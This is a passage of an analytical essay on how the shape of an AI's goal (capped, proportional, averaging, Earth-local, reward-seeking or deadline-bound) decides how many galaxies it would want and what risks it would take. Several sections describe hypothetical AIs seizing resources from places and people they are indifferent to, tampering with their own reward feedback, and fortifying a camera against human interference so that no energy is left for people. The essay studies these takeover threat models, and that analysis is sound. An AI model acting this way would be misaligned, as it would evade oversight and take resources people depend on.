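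Believing, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do, that alien civilizations very likely exist would therefore not be enough to make an AI with a low ceiling behave like a linear one. The views that interest them most have low ceilings, because on those views a happy society around a single star is more than halfway to the best possible. The existence of aliens would matter less to an AI with a higher ceiling. If K were 20 galaxies, the raffle AI's break-even risk would be about 95% even in an empty universe, so it would take the gamble whether or not aliens existed.

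The rest of the universe may contain nothing that counts toward a peculiar goal. Suppose an AI wants tablets engraved with one particular 1,000-digit number, and that each of 10^30 galaxies holds 10^41 tablets engraved with random 1,000-digit numbers. The expected number of matches is 10^71 × 10^-1000, or 10^-929. The AI could be almost certain that no other such tablets existed, unless someone else had a reason to choose the same number.

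An ordinary goal is more likely to have a background, meaning an amount that others have already produced. If one civilization in each of 10^30 galaxies made 10^14 paperclips (100 million tonnes) for its own use and then died out, the total would be 10^44, or 1,000 galaxies' worth. A raffle AI that was sure of this would accept a 99.9% chance of failure. An AI that wanted happy lives would have even more reason to expect a large background.

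Uncertainty has an even stronger effect on all-or-nothing goals. An AI that wants at least a million paperclips to exist anywhere has already succeeded if aliens have made a million that will last. Nothing it does matters in that case, so its choices depend only on the possibility that no one has. Similarly, an AI that wants no red paperclips anywhere has already failed if there are some beyond its reach, so it will act as if there are none.

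### Counting only the difference the AI makes

A ceiling on the difference the AI itself makes keeps the raffle AI cautious however many paperclips exist elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a plausible moral view could have such a ceiling, partly because of an argument in *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). That paper is about people who want to do good but dislike the risk that their own efforts achieve nothing. In a note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which includes their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill write that the argument works just as well against this kind of ceiling.

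The argument uses a choice between two actions whose results depend on a fair coin. In an AI's version, with amounts in galaxies' worth of paperclips, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Total if heads | Total if tails | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 either way |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 if heads, 20 + x if tails |

Action A leads to a total of 10 or 20 with equal chances, and action B leads to 10 or 20 + x with equal chances. If x is positive, B is better for anyone who cares about the total. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given target, and more likely to reach some. Philosophers call this stochastic dominance.

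Greaves and colleagues show that anyone who is averse to risk in the difference they make will still choose A if x is small enough. A difference-making ceiling can make this much worse. With K set to 10 galaxies, the raffle AI gives A a utility of 10/20, or 0.5. B's utility is zero half the time and less than 1 the other half, so its expected utility is below 0.5 and the AI would turn it down for any x, even 20 billion galaxies.

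Copies of such an AI could also leave each other worse off. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, two people each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives, and exactly one of the risky attempts will succeed. Suppose two copies of the raffle AI, with K at 2 galaxies, face the same kind of choice. Each can add 1.1 galaxies for certain or take an even chance of adding 4 or none, and exactly one of the two gambles would succeed. Each copy prefers the certain option, which has a utility of 1.1/3.1 = 0.355, to the risky one, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.333. Together they add 2.2 galaxies, but if both had taken the risk, they would have added 4 for certain.

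The copies would avoid this if each counted their combined contribution. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only the two copies. If the group included everyone who makes paperclips, the AI would again have a universe-wide goal and would have to take the background into account.

These objections show that a difference-making AI doesn't simply want there to be more paperclips. Its preferences can still be coherent, since it can maximize the expected value of a function of the difference it makes. Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, and an AI's goal might not be benevolent anyway.

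The difference an AI makes also depends on what would happen if it did nothing, which is hard to determine. If a rival would fill a galaxy with paperclips anyway, the AI makes no difference by getting there first, so it has no reason to race. If the rival would make staples instead, the AI would add a whole galaxy of paperclips by getting there first.

Whether "doing nothing" means shutting down or staying put also has a large effect on the AI's break-even risk in the standard test case. If the AI compares outcomes with what would exist had it shut down at the start, the galaxy it already holds counts towards its total, and its break-even risk is 2 × 10^-11. Suppose instead that it compares them with staying put, with K at one star system, and values losses by the mirror image of the raffle function. Success is then worth almost +1 and failure almost −1, so its break-even risk is about one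 half.

*Better difference-making views*, an online essay, proposes ways to repair such goals. One is to sort each action's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it doesn't matter which side of the coin leads to which outcome. In the example above, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + x. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 to both the worst and the best outcome, while B adds 10 to the worst and 10 + x to the best, so the AI chooses B. Another proposal is to let every option serve as a baseline, not just inaction. The AI could then avoid having to define doing nothing, but it would need a rule for combining the comparisons.

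### If the background is infinite

As a finite background grows, the raffle AI behaves more and more like a linear AI. If the background is infinite, its behaviour changes abruptly, because the raffle function has already reached its ceiling and neither gaining 20 billion galaxies nor losing the galaxies it has would change its utility. The same is true of the CARA AI. A linear or logarithmic AI also has no reason to prefer one action to another, because the total is infinite whatever it does.

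A ceiling on utility helps an AI that only suspects the background is infinite. That possibility adds the same finite amount to every option's expected utility, so the AI can ignore it and decide using the finite cases. For a linear AI that counts the whole universe, even a tiny chance of an infinite background makes every option's expected utility infinite, which is the same problem it has with unlimited prizes.

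In some number systems, such as the hyperreals, an infinite total plus one is larger than the infinite total. A linear AI that uses such numbers can still want every galaxy. A raffle AI with an infinite background would value every galaxy at nearly the same infinitely small amount, so it would gamble like a linear AI. But if it thought there was any chance that the background was finite, it would base its choices on that possibility.

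A linear AI has an easier solution because it can count only what it adds. In a finite universe this doesn't change its choices, because it subtracts the same background from every option. It would then want the 20 billionth galaxy as much as the first, even if there were infinitely many paperclips elsewhere. Greaves and colleagues note that maximizing the expected difference avoids the problems they describe for risk-averse agents. A raffle AI that was sure the universe was crowded would gamble like a linear AI, but if it switched to counting only what it adds, it would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk.

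An infinite universe could also give a linear AI diminishing returns. In another note in *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone with a linear view might use resources to raise the chance of producing infinite value, trying the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would go to a less promising method. They add that more resources might still appeal just as much, because an agent that could produce infinite value might want to produce as much of it as possible.

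## Goals about proportions and averages

An AI might want a high proportion of something instead of a large amount of it. For example, its goal might be to make most paperclips blue, or to keep the average paperclip as blue as possible. An AI with the second goal might stop at a single paperclip, while one that wanted to turn as much of the universe as possible into blue paperclips would want every galaxy it could reach. Whether an AI with a goal about a proportion or average wants more galaxies depends on the total it divides by and who can change that total.

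Suppose an AI makes blue paperclips and its rivals make red ones. Let b and r be the numbers of blue and red paperclips, in units of one galaxy's worth (10^41 paperclips).

### The share of all matter

If the AI wants blue paperclips to make up as much of the universe's matter as possible, its utility is b/M, where M is the total amount of matter. The AI can't change M, so each galaxy adds the same amount, 1/M. In the standard test case, this AI would stake its galaxy on a one in 20 billion chance, just as an AI that counted blue paperclips would.

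A share can't exceed 100%, but the AI could never get close to that. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* cites an estimate that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach. On that estimate, the AI could hold at most about 0.65% of all matter, so it would want everything it could reach.

The two AIs behave differently when they don't know how large the total is. If there were a 1% chance that a million times as many galaxies would come within reach, an AI that counts paperclips would plan mostly for that possibility. An AI that wants the largest share of the reachable matter would score at most 1 either way, so it would give that possibility only about 1% of the weight. It would also be safe from lotteries with ever larger prizes, because no prize could be worth more than 1.

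A small change in what counts as the total can remove the AI's reason to want more galaxies. If the AI divides by the matter it controls, it can score 100% by making one paperclip and giving everything else away. If it divides by the matter still within reach, it can raise its score by waiting. Once the expansion of the universe has put other groups of galaxies out of its reach, an AI that has turned its own group into paperclips would score 100% without ever leaving it.

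### The share of paperclips that are blue

An AI that wants the largest possible share of all paperclips to be blue has the utility function b/(b + r), where b is the amount of blue paperclips and r is the amount of red ones made by its rivals. Its marginal value is r/(b + r)^2. These are the raffle AI's formulas with r in place of K, so how much the AI wants depends on how much its rivals have made. If they have made a tonne of red paperclips, a billion tonnes of blue ones bring the share to within one part in a billion of 100%. If they have made 100 galaxies' worth, the AI would accept a 99% chance of failure in the standard test case.

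If no red paperclips exist, the first blue one brings the blue share to 100%, and further galaxies add nothing directly. The AI would still want to stop anyone from making a red one, but unlike an AI with an absolute ban on red paperclips, it can also protect the share by making more blue ones. Once it has made a galaxy's worth, a single red one lowers the share by only one part in 10^41.

The AI can also raise its share by destroying red paperclips, and whether this works better than making blue ones depends on who is ahead:

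| Starting point | After making one more galaxy's worth of blue | After destroying one galaxy's worth of red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 blue, 99 red (1%) | 1.98% | 1.01% |
| 99 blue, 1 red (99%) | 99.01% | 100% |

An AI that wanted to maximize the share of paperclips that are blue would mostly make blue ones while they were a minority, and mostly destroy its rivals' red ones once blue ones dominated. If the share counted every paperclip ever made, destroying red ones would achieve nothing, but preventing new red ones would still help. If the AI instead wanted to maximize the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, it would always gain as much from making a blue one as from destroying a red one.

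These figures assume that the rivals' output doesn't depend on what the AI does. If rivals instead fill every galaxy the AI leaves alone, b + r is always 20 billion galaxies' worth, and the AI's utility is b/20 billion, which is linear in b. Each galaxy the AI takes adds blue paperclips and also prevents red ones, so it would want the last galaxy as much as the first.

Two AIs would have a reason to agree to stop expanding if one wanted a larger share of things to be blue and the other wanted a larger share to be red. If both doubled their output, the shares would stay the same, and they would have taken any risks of expanding for nothing. Two AIs that each wanted more paperclips of their own would both end up with fewer under such a deal.

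### Average quality

Suppose every paperclip has a score for how blue it is, from 0 for red to 1 for perfect blue, with shades of purple in between. An AI might want the average score to be as high as possible. (If every paperclip is either red or perfectly blue, the average score equals the share of paperclips that are blue.) The matching goal about amounts is to maximize the total score.

If only the AI's own paperclips count, one perfect blue paperclip brings the average to 1. A second galaxy full of identical paperclips would leave it there, and a single slightly purple one would lower it. In the standard test case, the average would be the same whether the AI succeeded or failed, so the AI would have no reason to try or to refuse. A galaxy could still help it indirectly, for instance by supporting research into a better blue. An AI that maximized the total score instead would want all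 20 billion galaxies.

Other makers' paperclips change the picture. If there are Z of them with an average score of c, and the AI adds n paperclips that each score q, the average rises by

(q − c) × n/(n + Z)

The last part is the share formula with Z in place of r. If the AI's paperclips are better than the existing average, each galaxy of them raises the average, though by less and less once n passes Z. If they are worse, making any lowers the average, so the AI would rather make none.

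In population ethics, this goal is called average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, its rankings converge to those of critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up each life's welfare minus a fixed critical level, here the background's average welfare. This is because, in the formula above, n/(n + Z) is close to n/Z when Z is much larger than n, so the average rises by about n × (q − c)/Z, which is proportional to n.

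How large the background has to be depends on the options. Suppose the AI can make one galaxy's worth of perfect blue paperclips, or 100 galaxies' worth of purple ones that score 0.6. If there are no other paperclips, it prefers the perfect ones. Now suppose others have made paperclips with an average score of 0.5. On the critical-level view, the perfect ones are worth 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the purple ones 100 × 0.1 = 10. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for the size of background above which an averaging agent must agree:

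(100 × 0.5 − 1 × 10) / (10 − 0.5) ≈ 4.2 galaxies' worth

With five galaxies' worth in the background, the purple paperclips would bring the average to 0.595, and the perfect ones would bring it to only 0.583. So an AI that would have made the smaller number of perfect paperclips without the background would now fill 100 galaxies with paperclips that are barely above average.

Tarsney and Thomas call this result Repugnant Addition when it is applied to people. For a suitable background, adding a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than adding a population with wonderful lives. A happy background causes the opposite problem. If a million people have a welfare of 5, adding a million more with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 3, while adding one person in misery, at −10, lowers it by less than 0.0001. On this view, adding the miserable life is better. An averaging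 AI surrounded by aliens with better lives than it could create would leave its galaxies empty.

A compromise view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards a ceiling. An AI with this goal and no neighbours would want more galaxies until the function levelled off. In a large enough world, it would behave like an averaging AI. Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the world must be, because the function could stay almost linear up to any given size.

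### How many others there are

How strongly an averaging AI wants more galaxies therefore depends on the size of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived on Earth. They also cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilization spread across space could support 10^52 simulated lives of 100 years each. That is 5 × 10^30 lives per star if the lives are divided evenly among 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each.

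If Earth's past animals were the whole background and an AI filled one star system with excellent lives, those lives would outnumber the animals ten billion to one. The average would then be within about one part in ten billion of the highest the AI could achieve. The AI's break-even risk in the standard test case would be about 10^-11, even lower than that of the raffle AI with K at one star system.

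The answer changes if there are advanced civilizations elsewhere. Suppose the universe is 154 times as large as its reachable part, and one civilization fills each of the other 153 regions of that size with lives worse than those the AI creates. The background is then 153 times as large as everything the AI could add, and the 20 billionth galaxy adds only about 1.3% less than the first.

Tarsney and Thomas work through an intermediate case in which the background is larger than the present population but much smaller than the possible future one. They ask how much welfare an average utilitarian should have today's people give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent the future population from existing. In their example, 10^10 people are alive with a welfare of 1, the future would hold 10^17 people with a welfare of 2, the background has an average welfare of 0 and the risk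 is 50%. Their results imply that giving up 1% of present welfare is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least these amounts:

| Size of background | Smallest worthwhile reduction in risk | Would a future twice as large matter twice as much? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 percentage points | No |
| 10^13 | 0.00025 percentage points | No |
| 10^20 | 0.00000005 percentage points | Yes, almost |

If the background population is 10^13 people, the future matters enormously, but its exact size hardly matters, because 10^17 people already far outnumber the background. An AI in this case would strongly want to grow to many times the size of the background and would then lose interest in growing further.

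If the background is infinite, nothing the AI adds can change the average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an averaging agent could then use the critical-level view directly, since averaging approaches that view as the background grows. The agent would want every galaxy it could fill with better-than-average lives. They note that this would first require defining the average of an infinite population.

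An AI could also make the background smaller by counting only what exists from now on. Tarsney and Thomas show that agents who do this can work against each other, and an AI could work against its own later self. Suppose it must make one paperclip today, which either scores 0.1 and rusts away overnight or scores 0 and lasts. Tomorrow it must make either three paperclips that score 0.6 each or one that scores 0.7.

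If today's self makes the paperclip worth 0.1, that paperclip will have rusted away by tomorrow, and tomorrow's self will make the single one worth 0.7. If today's self makes the worthless paperclip, it will still be there tomorrow, and tomorrow's self will make the three worth 0.6 each, because the average will then be 0.45 instead of 0.35. Today's self counts the paperclips from both days, so it compares an average of 0.4 with one of 0.45 and makes the worthless paperclip on purpose. Both selves would have preferred the 0.1 paperclip followed by the three worth 0.6. Tarsney and Thomas think that a single agent might avoid the problem by making a plan and sticking to it.

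### When the AI doesn't know how many others there are

Averaging has strange effects on an agent that is unsure how many others exist. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney (2023) imagines Ava, an average utilitarian who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the view that hers is the only mind. If solipsism is false, she believes there are 10^18 minds. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

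If the others exist, the generous option raises average welfare by 10^-12 and the selfish one by 10^-18. If Ava is alone, the selfish option raises it by 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance of being alone adds 10^-9 to the expected average. She therefore chooses the selfish option, though she is almost certain that the generous one would do a million times as much good. Tarsney credits Caspar Oesterheld with first noticing the problem, in a 2017 blog post.

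Solipsism is only the most extreme case. An average utilitarian might think there is a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10^20 minds and a 99% chance that it will contain 10^50. The same improvement changes the average 10^30 times as much if the universe is the smaller one, so she should plan almost entirely for that possibility.

Unlike Ava, who is deciding how to help minds that already exist, an AI that wants more galaxies is deciding how many minds to add. In a nearly empty universe, it would hardly need to add any. If it has n lives of its own and there are Z others, adding another life as good as its own raises the average in proportion to Z/(n + Z)^2, which for a given n is largest when Z equals n. So the AI should give most weight to the possibility that the other lives are about as numerous as its own.

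Suppose an AI has filled its one galaxy with excellent lives and could try to fill the rest, with a 1% chance of failure. If Earth's past animals are the only others, trying lowers its expected utility by about 10^-12 (measured as a fraction of the gap in quality between the lives it creates and theirs). If there are also a thousand other civilizations, each as large as any it could build and with lives as poor as those animals', trying raises its expected utility by about 10^-3. The AI should therefore try if it thinks the probability of the second case is more than about one in a billion.

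Ignoring very unlikely hypotheses would rescue Ava from solipsism, but not the average utilitarian who thinks there is a 1% chance of a small universe. Another proposal, from Teruji Thomas, is to divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. Tarsney objects that this rule can prefer an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Suppose a fair coin decides the results of two options:

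| Option | If heads | If tails | Score under Thomas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 190/10 = 19 |
| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 120/10 = 12 |

The second option has the higher average on either side of the coin, but the rule picks the first.

A third response changes the probabilities instead of the values. On one theory of evidence, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. If one universe has 10^30 times as many minds as another, this multiplies its relative odds by 10^30, which cancels the smaller effect that each act has on its average. An averaging AI that counted itself among the observers and reasoned this way would no longer give small universes such disproportionate weight.

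### Holding more than half

An AI might care only about whether blue paperclips outnumber red ones, with utility 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. A galaxy then matters only if it helps the AI gain or keep a blue majority. If its rivals have a fixed 1,000 galaxies' worth of red paperclips, the AI needs 1,001 galaxies' worth of blue ones. The first 1,000 are worthless to it unless it can get one more, and the 1,002nd is useful only as a spare.

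In the standard test case, an AI that faced those rivals would try for all 20 billion galaxies however small its chance of success, because staying put would mean certain defeat. If the rivals had only half a galaxy's worth, the AI would already be ahead and would refuse any risk. The risk an AI would accept would change less abruptly if it cared about the size of its share, with a break-even risk of 99.9% in the first case and 33% in the second.

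The matching goal about amounts is a capped one, such as making at least 1,001 galaxies' worth of blue paperclips. An AI with that goal can stop once it has made them, whatever its rivals do. The majority AI's target rises whenever a rival grows, so a lead of one galaxy is safe only if the rivals can't expand. If they can, the AI needs more than half of everything within reach, or ten billion and one galaxies, to make its lead safe. Two AIs with opposite majority goals would race to get that many galaxies, and each could also get ahead by destroying what the other had made.

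Aliens beyond the AI's reach may already have made more red paperclips than 20 billion galaxies could match. In that case a universe-wide majority is impossible whatever the AI does, so it would base its choices on the chance that they haven't.

Being the largest maker can take far less than a majority. Against 1,000 rivals with one galaxy each, the AI would need more than 1,000 galaxies for a majority but only slightly more than one to be the largest. It might also care about its exact rank and lose one unit of utility for every maker ahead of it. If its rivals had 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 galaxies, each further galaxy would take it past one more of them. Its utility would rise linearly until about the thousandth galaxy and then stop rising.

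In the table, the AI makes n paperclips, each with a score of q, and others make Z paperclips with an average score of c.

| Goal | Utility | Who controls the denominator | Does the next galaxy add value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest blue share of all matter | b/M | Nobody | Yes, always the same amount |
| Largest blue share of all paperclips, if rivals' output is fixed | b/(b + r) | The AI and its rivals | Yes, but very little once b is far above r, and nothing if r is zero |
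| Largest blue share of all paperclips, if rivals fill every galaxy the AI leaves | b/20 billion | Nobody, since every galaxy ends up full | Yes, always the same amount |
| Highest average score for the AI's own paperclips | q | The AI | No |
| Highest average score for all paperclips | c + (q − c) × n/(n + Z) | The AI and other makers | Yes if q is above c, though very little once n is far above Z; it does harm if q is below c |
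| More blue paperclips than red | 1 if b > r, otherwise 0 | The AI and its rivals | Only if it takes the AI past half or helps to keep it there |

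## Goals tied to Earth, to the agent itself or to a time

Most of the goals so far cover everything an AI could reach. An AI might instead want as many paperclips as possible on Earth, a high reward for itself, or a task finished by Friday. These goals are limited to a place, an agent or a time, so a galaxy millions of light years away usually has no direct value to the AI. The AI would want it only as a source of supplies or protection that help it achieve its goal.

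### How much Earth can hold

An AI with an Earth-local goal, one that concerns only what happens on or near Earth, soon runs out of room. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible lying on Earth's surface. Mild steel starts to deform under about 25,000 tonnes per square metre, so a heavier pile would crush the clips at the bottom. Earth's whole surface (5 × 10^14 square metres) could therefore hold at most about 10^25 one-gram paperclips. Earth's own iron, about a third of the planet's mass, would make 2 × 10^27, so the AI has no use for iron from anywhere else.

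It could also have too much energy. Factories give off heat, and a surface at 1,000 kelvin, which is hot enough to glow red, radiates about 57,000 watts per square metre, or 3 × 10^19 watts over the whole Earth. Ord estimates the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts, so less than a ten-millionth of that output would heat Earth's surface to 1,000 kelvin.

If "on Earth" included everywhere inside the Moon's orbit, there would be room for far more paperclips. But gravity would crush them long before their mass reached about 130,000 times the Sun's, the point at which everything inside that sphere would collapse into a black hole. Even that much iron could come from 260 million average stars, about a quarter of one percent of the stars in a galaxy.

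The AI would want far more if it counted how many years the paperclips lasted as well as how many there were. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If keeping Earth's paperclips in repair took as much power as Earth now receives from the Sun, 2 × 10^17 watts, one Sun's worth of matter would last 1.6 × 10^21 years, and a galaxy's stars about 10^32 years. Each further star would add about the same number of years, so the value to the AI would grow in proportion to its fuel, even though its goal concerns a single planet. Only fuel that the AI can get to Earth counts, though.

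### Taking from places the AI doesn't care about

An Earth-local AI is indifferent to the condition of the rest of the universe. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model that divides the universe into regions to work out when an agent would take resources from places it is indifferent to. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each, and more resources give it more actions to choose from. An action can change a region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. New resources go into a single pool, which the agent can spend in any region at the next step. The agent's utility depends only on the universe's final state.

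An agent is indifferent to a region if it gets the same utility from that region whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields something new and uses up nothing permanently. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy but later returns it. They prove that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, some equally good plan includes it. If what it yields also lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every best plan takes something from the region.

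"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" models a universe of bits that an agent can burn for energy. In a region it doesn't value, the agent almost always burns all the bits, or all but one. The paper then applies this result to an AI that is indifferent to people. Each square metre of land on Earth receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living things. The paper argues that the AI would have reason to take this energy even though space holds far more, because it can take both. By the same reasoning, an AI whose goals concern only Earth has a motive to strip Mars, the asteroids and eventually the Sun.

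The model's shared pool assumes that delivery uses no resources and is almost immediate, which is a reasonable simplification for neighboring regions of one planet. Iron mined in Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and iron from most of the galaxies the AI could reach would never arrive.

The stronger theorem applies only if the resources gained can be used in the plan they improve, so it doesn't cover a galaxy whose matter can't be brought home. The weaker one may still apply, but it shows only that taking the galaxy is no worse than leaving it, and in practice the slightest drawback would make leaving it better. A participant in *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, an online discussion of the paper, expects similar results across a wide class of toy models but wants more work on how sensitive this result is to changes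 in the model. Adding distance to the model changes the result a great deal.

### Bringing things home

An AI whose goals concern only Earth could bring matter home from at most 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, because nothing that travels more than halfway to the farthest of them can return. Signals sent from beyond that point can't reach Earth either.

Real speeds reduce the number further. A craft that keeps up a fraction F of light speed in both directions can return from F/2 of the full radius. If the craft stays there and sends its results home by light signal, the limit is F/(1 + F). Cubing these fractions and multiplying by 20 billion gives the number of galaxies:

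| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies from which a craft can return | Galaxies from which a signal can return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 million | 15 million |
| 50% | 310 million | 740 million |
| 80% | 1.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 100% | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |

Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated how long such round trips would take in a rocket that always accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity. The crew would age about a century, while 36 billion years would pass in the Milky Way if the rocket covered 90% of the maximum distance, and 72 billion if it covered 99%. The Sun would have become a white dwarf long before then, so the AI would have to keep Earth going by other means until the cargo arrived. If it needed the cargo within the Sun's remaining five billion years or so, it could use nothing from beyond about 2.5 billion light years,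 which leaves at most 70 million galaxies even at light speed.

*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper 2018) proposes that an advanced civilization would surround stars with energy collectors and use the stars' own output to push them towards its center before the expansion of the universe carries them away. Hooper finds that this works best for stars of 0.2 to 1 solar masses, out to several tens of megaparsecs, and could give the civilization several thousand times as much energy. A sphere with a radius of 30 megaparsecs (about 100 million light years) holds about 4,500 galaxies at Ord's average density.

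*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) objects that no known technology can move stars and that Sun-like stars last only about ten billion years. It proposes migrating instead to a rich cluster of galaxies, where a civilization could move from star to star and keep warm for up to ten trillion years. An AI whose goal is tied to Earth could do this only by taking the planet with it.

It could also have energy sent home as radiation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on the idea that old civilizations may be waiting for the universe to cool, considers converting mass into radiation where it is found and beaming it to a receiver such as a black hole. Half of the radiation must go the opposite way to balance momentum, so at least half is lost.

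An AI might want only information from distant galaxies, such as the results of long calculations. Ord concludes that a billion galaxies computing early might do only about as much as a single galaxy that waits for the universe to cool, because erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. Results from other groups of galaxies would have to reach home before the groups lose contact in about 150 billion years, when the background temperature will be about 1/6,000 of today's. By 500 billion years, the temperature will have fallen by a further factor of about a billion.

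An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on Earth at one time therefore needs at most the solar system, and perhaps a few nearby stars as a reserve. If it also wants the paperclips to last, it would use the fuel in the whole Milky Way. Andromeda's fuel would be useful too, since Ord expects the two galaxies to merge anyway. In the standard test case, an AI that could use only those two galaxies would break even at a 50% chance of failure, assuming they are equal in size. If Hooper's scheme worked and gave it 4,500 galaxies' worth of fuel, it would break even at about a 99.98% chance of failure.

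An Earth-local AI might also want outposts as protection, because an outpost that saw attackers pass could send a warning at light speed. According to an article in the magazine Lightspeed, the nearest star is 4.24 light years away and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.52 million light years away. If attackers moved at 99% of light speed, an outpost at the nearest star would give about 16 days' notice, and one in Andromeda about 25,000 years.

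Telescopes near Earth would give little warning of an attack. Ord explains that a civilization expanding at close to light speed arrives only shortly after the light that first reveals it. The zone the AI would need to defend is limited, because only attackers now within 16.5 billion light years could ever affect Earth. The AI could watch that zone from a few outposts without using any of the stars in its galaxies.

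### Guarding a reward

*Arbital's Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed, an even narrower goal than a paperclip count on Earth. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by giving it a number, called a reward, that is higher when the system does well. An AI that cared only about its own reward would have a goal similar to keeping the button pressed.

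In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter summarize a paper they wrote with Michael Osborne in 2022. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an AI, which tries to make it as high as possible. The AI's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it can't tell which of the two determines its reward. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on the AI cares about what the camera sees.

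After that, Cohen and Hutter argue, the AI never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk. The AI would want all of Earth's usable energy to build a fortress around its camera, which would leave none for people to live on.

The argument requires that the AI can interfere with its own feedback and that it takes both hypotheses seriously instead of starting out convinced that the box is what counts. The AI must also think the experiment is worth doing, which Cohen and Hutter expect if it doesn't risk much reward. Finally, it must be possible for the AI to gain that much power and defeat people who resist. Cohen and Hutter suggest considering a ban on AIs that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans.

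It is also an open question whether training with rewards produces an AI that wants reward at all. In a December 2025 post listed on GreaterWrong's *Reward functions* index page, Alexander Turner disputes that recent "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing the intended task) shows that it does.

Cohen and Hutter discuss only the energy on Earth. How much more a reward-guarding AI would want depends on how it values time. Suppose its yearly chance of losing the camera is one in a million with one star system, and is inversely proportional to its resources. If it wants only to keep the camera safe for the next thousand years, its chance of failing is about 10^-3 with a star system and 10^-14 with a galaxy. Having all 20 billion galaxies could lower the risk by at most another 10^-14, so the break-even risk is about 10^-11, the same as for an AI that wants only a few tonnes of paperclips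 to win a raffle.

Now suppose the AI wants as many years of reward as possible and values each year equally. At a yearly risk of one in a million, it can expect a million years. With a galaxy's resources it could expect 10^17 years, and with all 20 billion galaxies 2 × 10^27. Because expected years rise in proportion to resources, the AI would risk its galaxy for a one in 20 billion chance of getting them all, as would an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible everywhere. This assumes that resources in distant galaxies help to guard a camera on Earth. If only the 2.5 billion galaxies within return distance helped, the AI would still accept a one in 2.5 billion chance of success.

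### Which copies count as "me"

If the AI built a second AI in Andromeda, with its own camera and perfect reward, the first AI's outcome might or might not improve. That depends on whether the first AI counts the second as itself, and intelligence alone may not settle the question.

| What counts as the agent | If it wants to survive | If it wants as much reward as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine running now | Defences at home, no copies | Defences and fuel that it can bring home |
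| Any exact copy, where one is enough | A few spares in distant galaxies | A few spares, with long-lasting fuel for one of them |
| All copies, added together | Survivors in every galaxy | A camera in every galaxy |

The AI in the last row has a linear goal. Two AIs trained in the same way could therefore want very different numbers of galaxies, even though each cares only about its own reward.

An AI in the first row would also have a reason not to copy itself. An exact copy would have the same goal, "my reward", but "my" would refer to the copy, so the copy would want energy for its own camera and might take it from the original's. The original could instead build machines whose goal is to protect the original's camera, but then it would be relying on a new design to have exactly the goal it intended.

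An AI could also count a copy as itself only until the copy has changed too much. Ord suggests that a civilization whose values had drifted far enough might seem to have been replaced instead of surviving. If each of the AI's colonies had a one-in-a-million chance each year of changing too much to count as "me", a colony would count for about a million years on average. That limits the value of each galaxy but not the number of galaxies the AI wants, because a probe can be switched off for the journey and start to drift only after it arrives.

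An AI might also identify itself with a single continuous train of thought. Adding computers in other galaxies would then help it little, because a long chain of steps can't run in many separate places at once. Ord expects the largest calculation of this kind to use the largest available cluster of matter and run very slowly in the cold, distant future. Such an AI might want to move to a rich cluster and defend it, but would have no direct use for galaxies elsewhere.

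### Tasks that end

A deadline limits an AI's reach because the AI has to get to resources and bring them back in time. If it wants to win a chess match tomorrow, nothing more than half a light day away could help, which is about three times the distance to Neptune. If the deadline is in 100 years, the limit is 50 light years, and a sphere of that radius holds about 2,000 stars at the stellar density near the Sun. Matter from Andromeda would be useful only if the deadline were more than five million years away.

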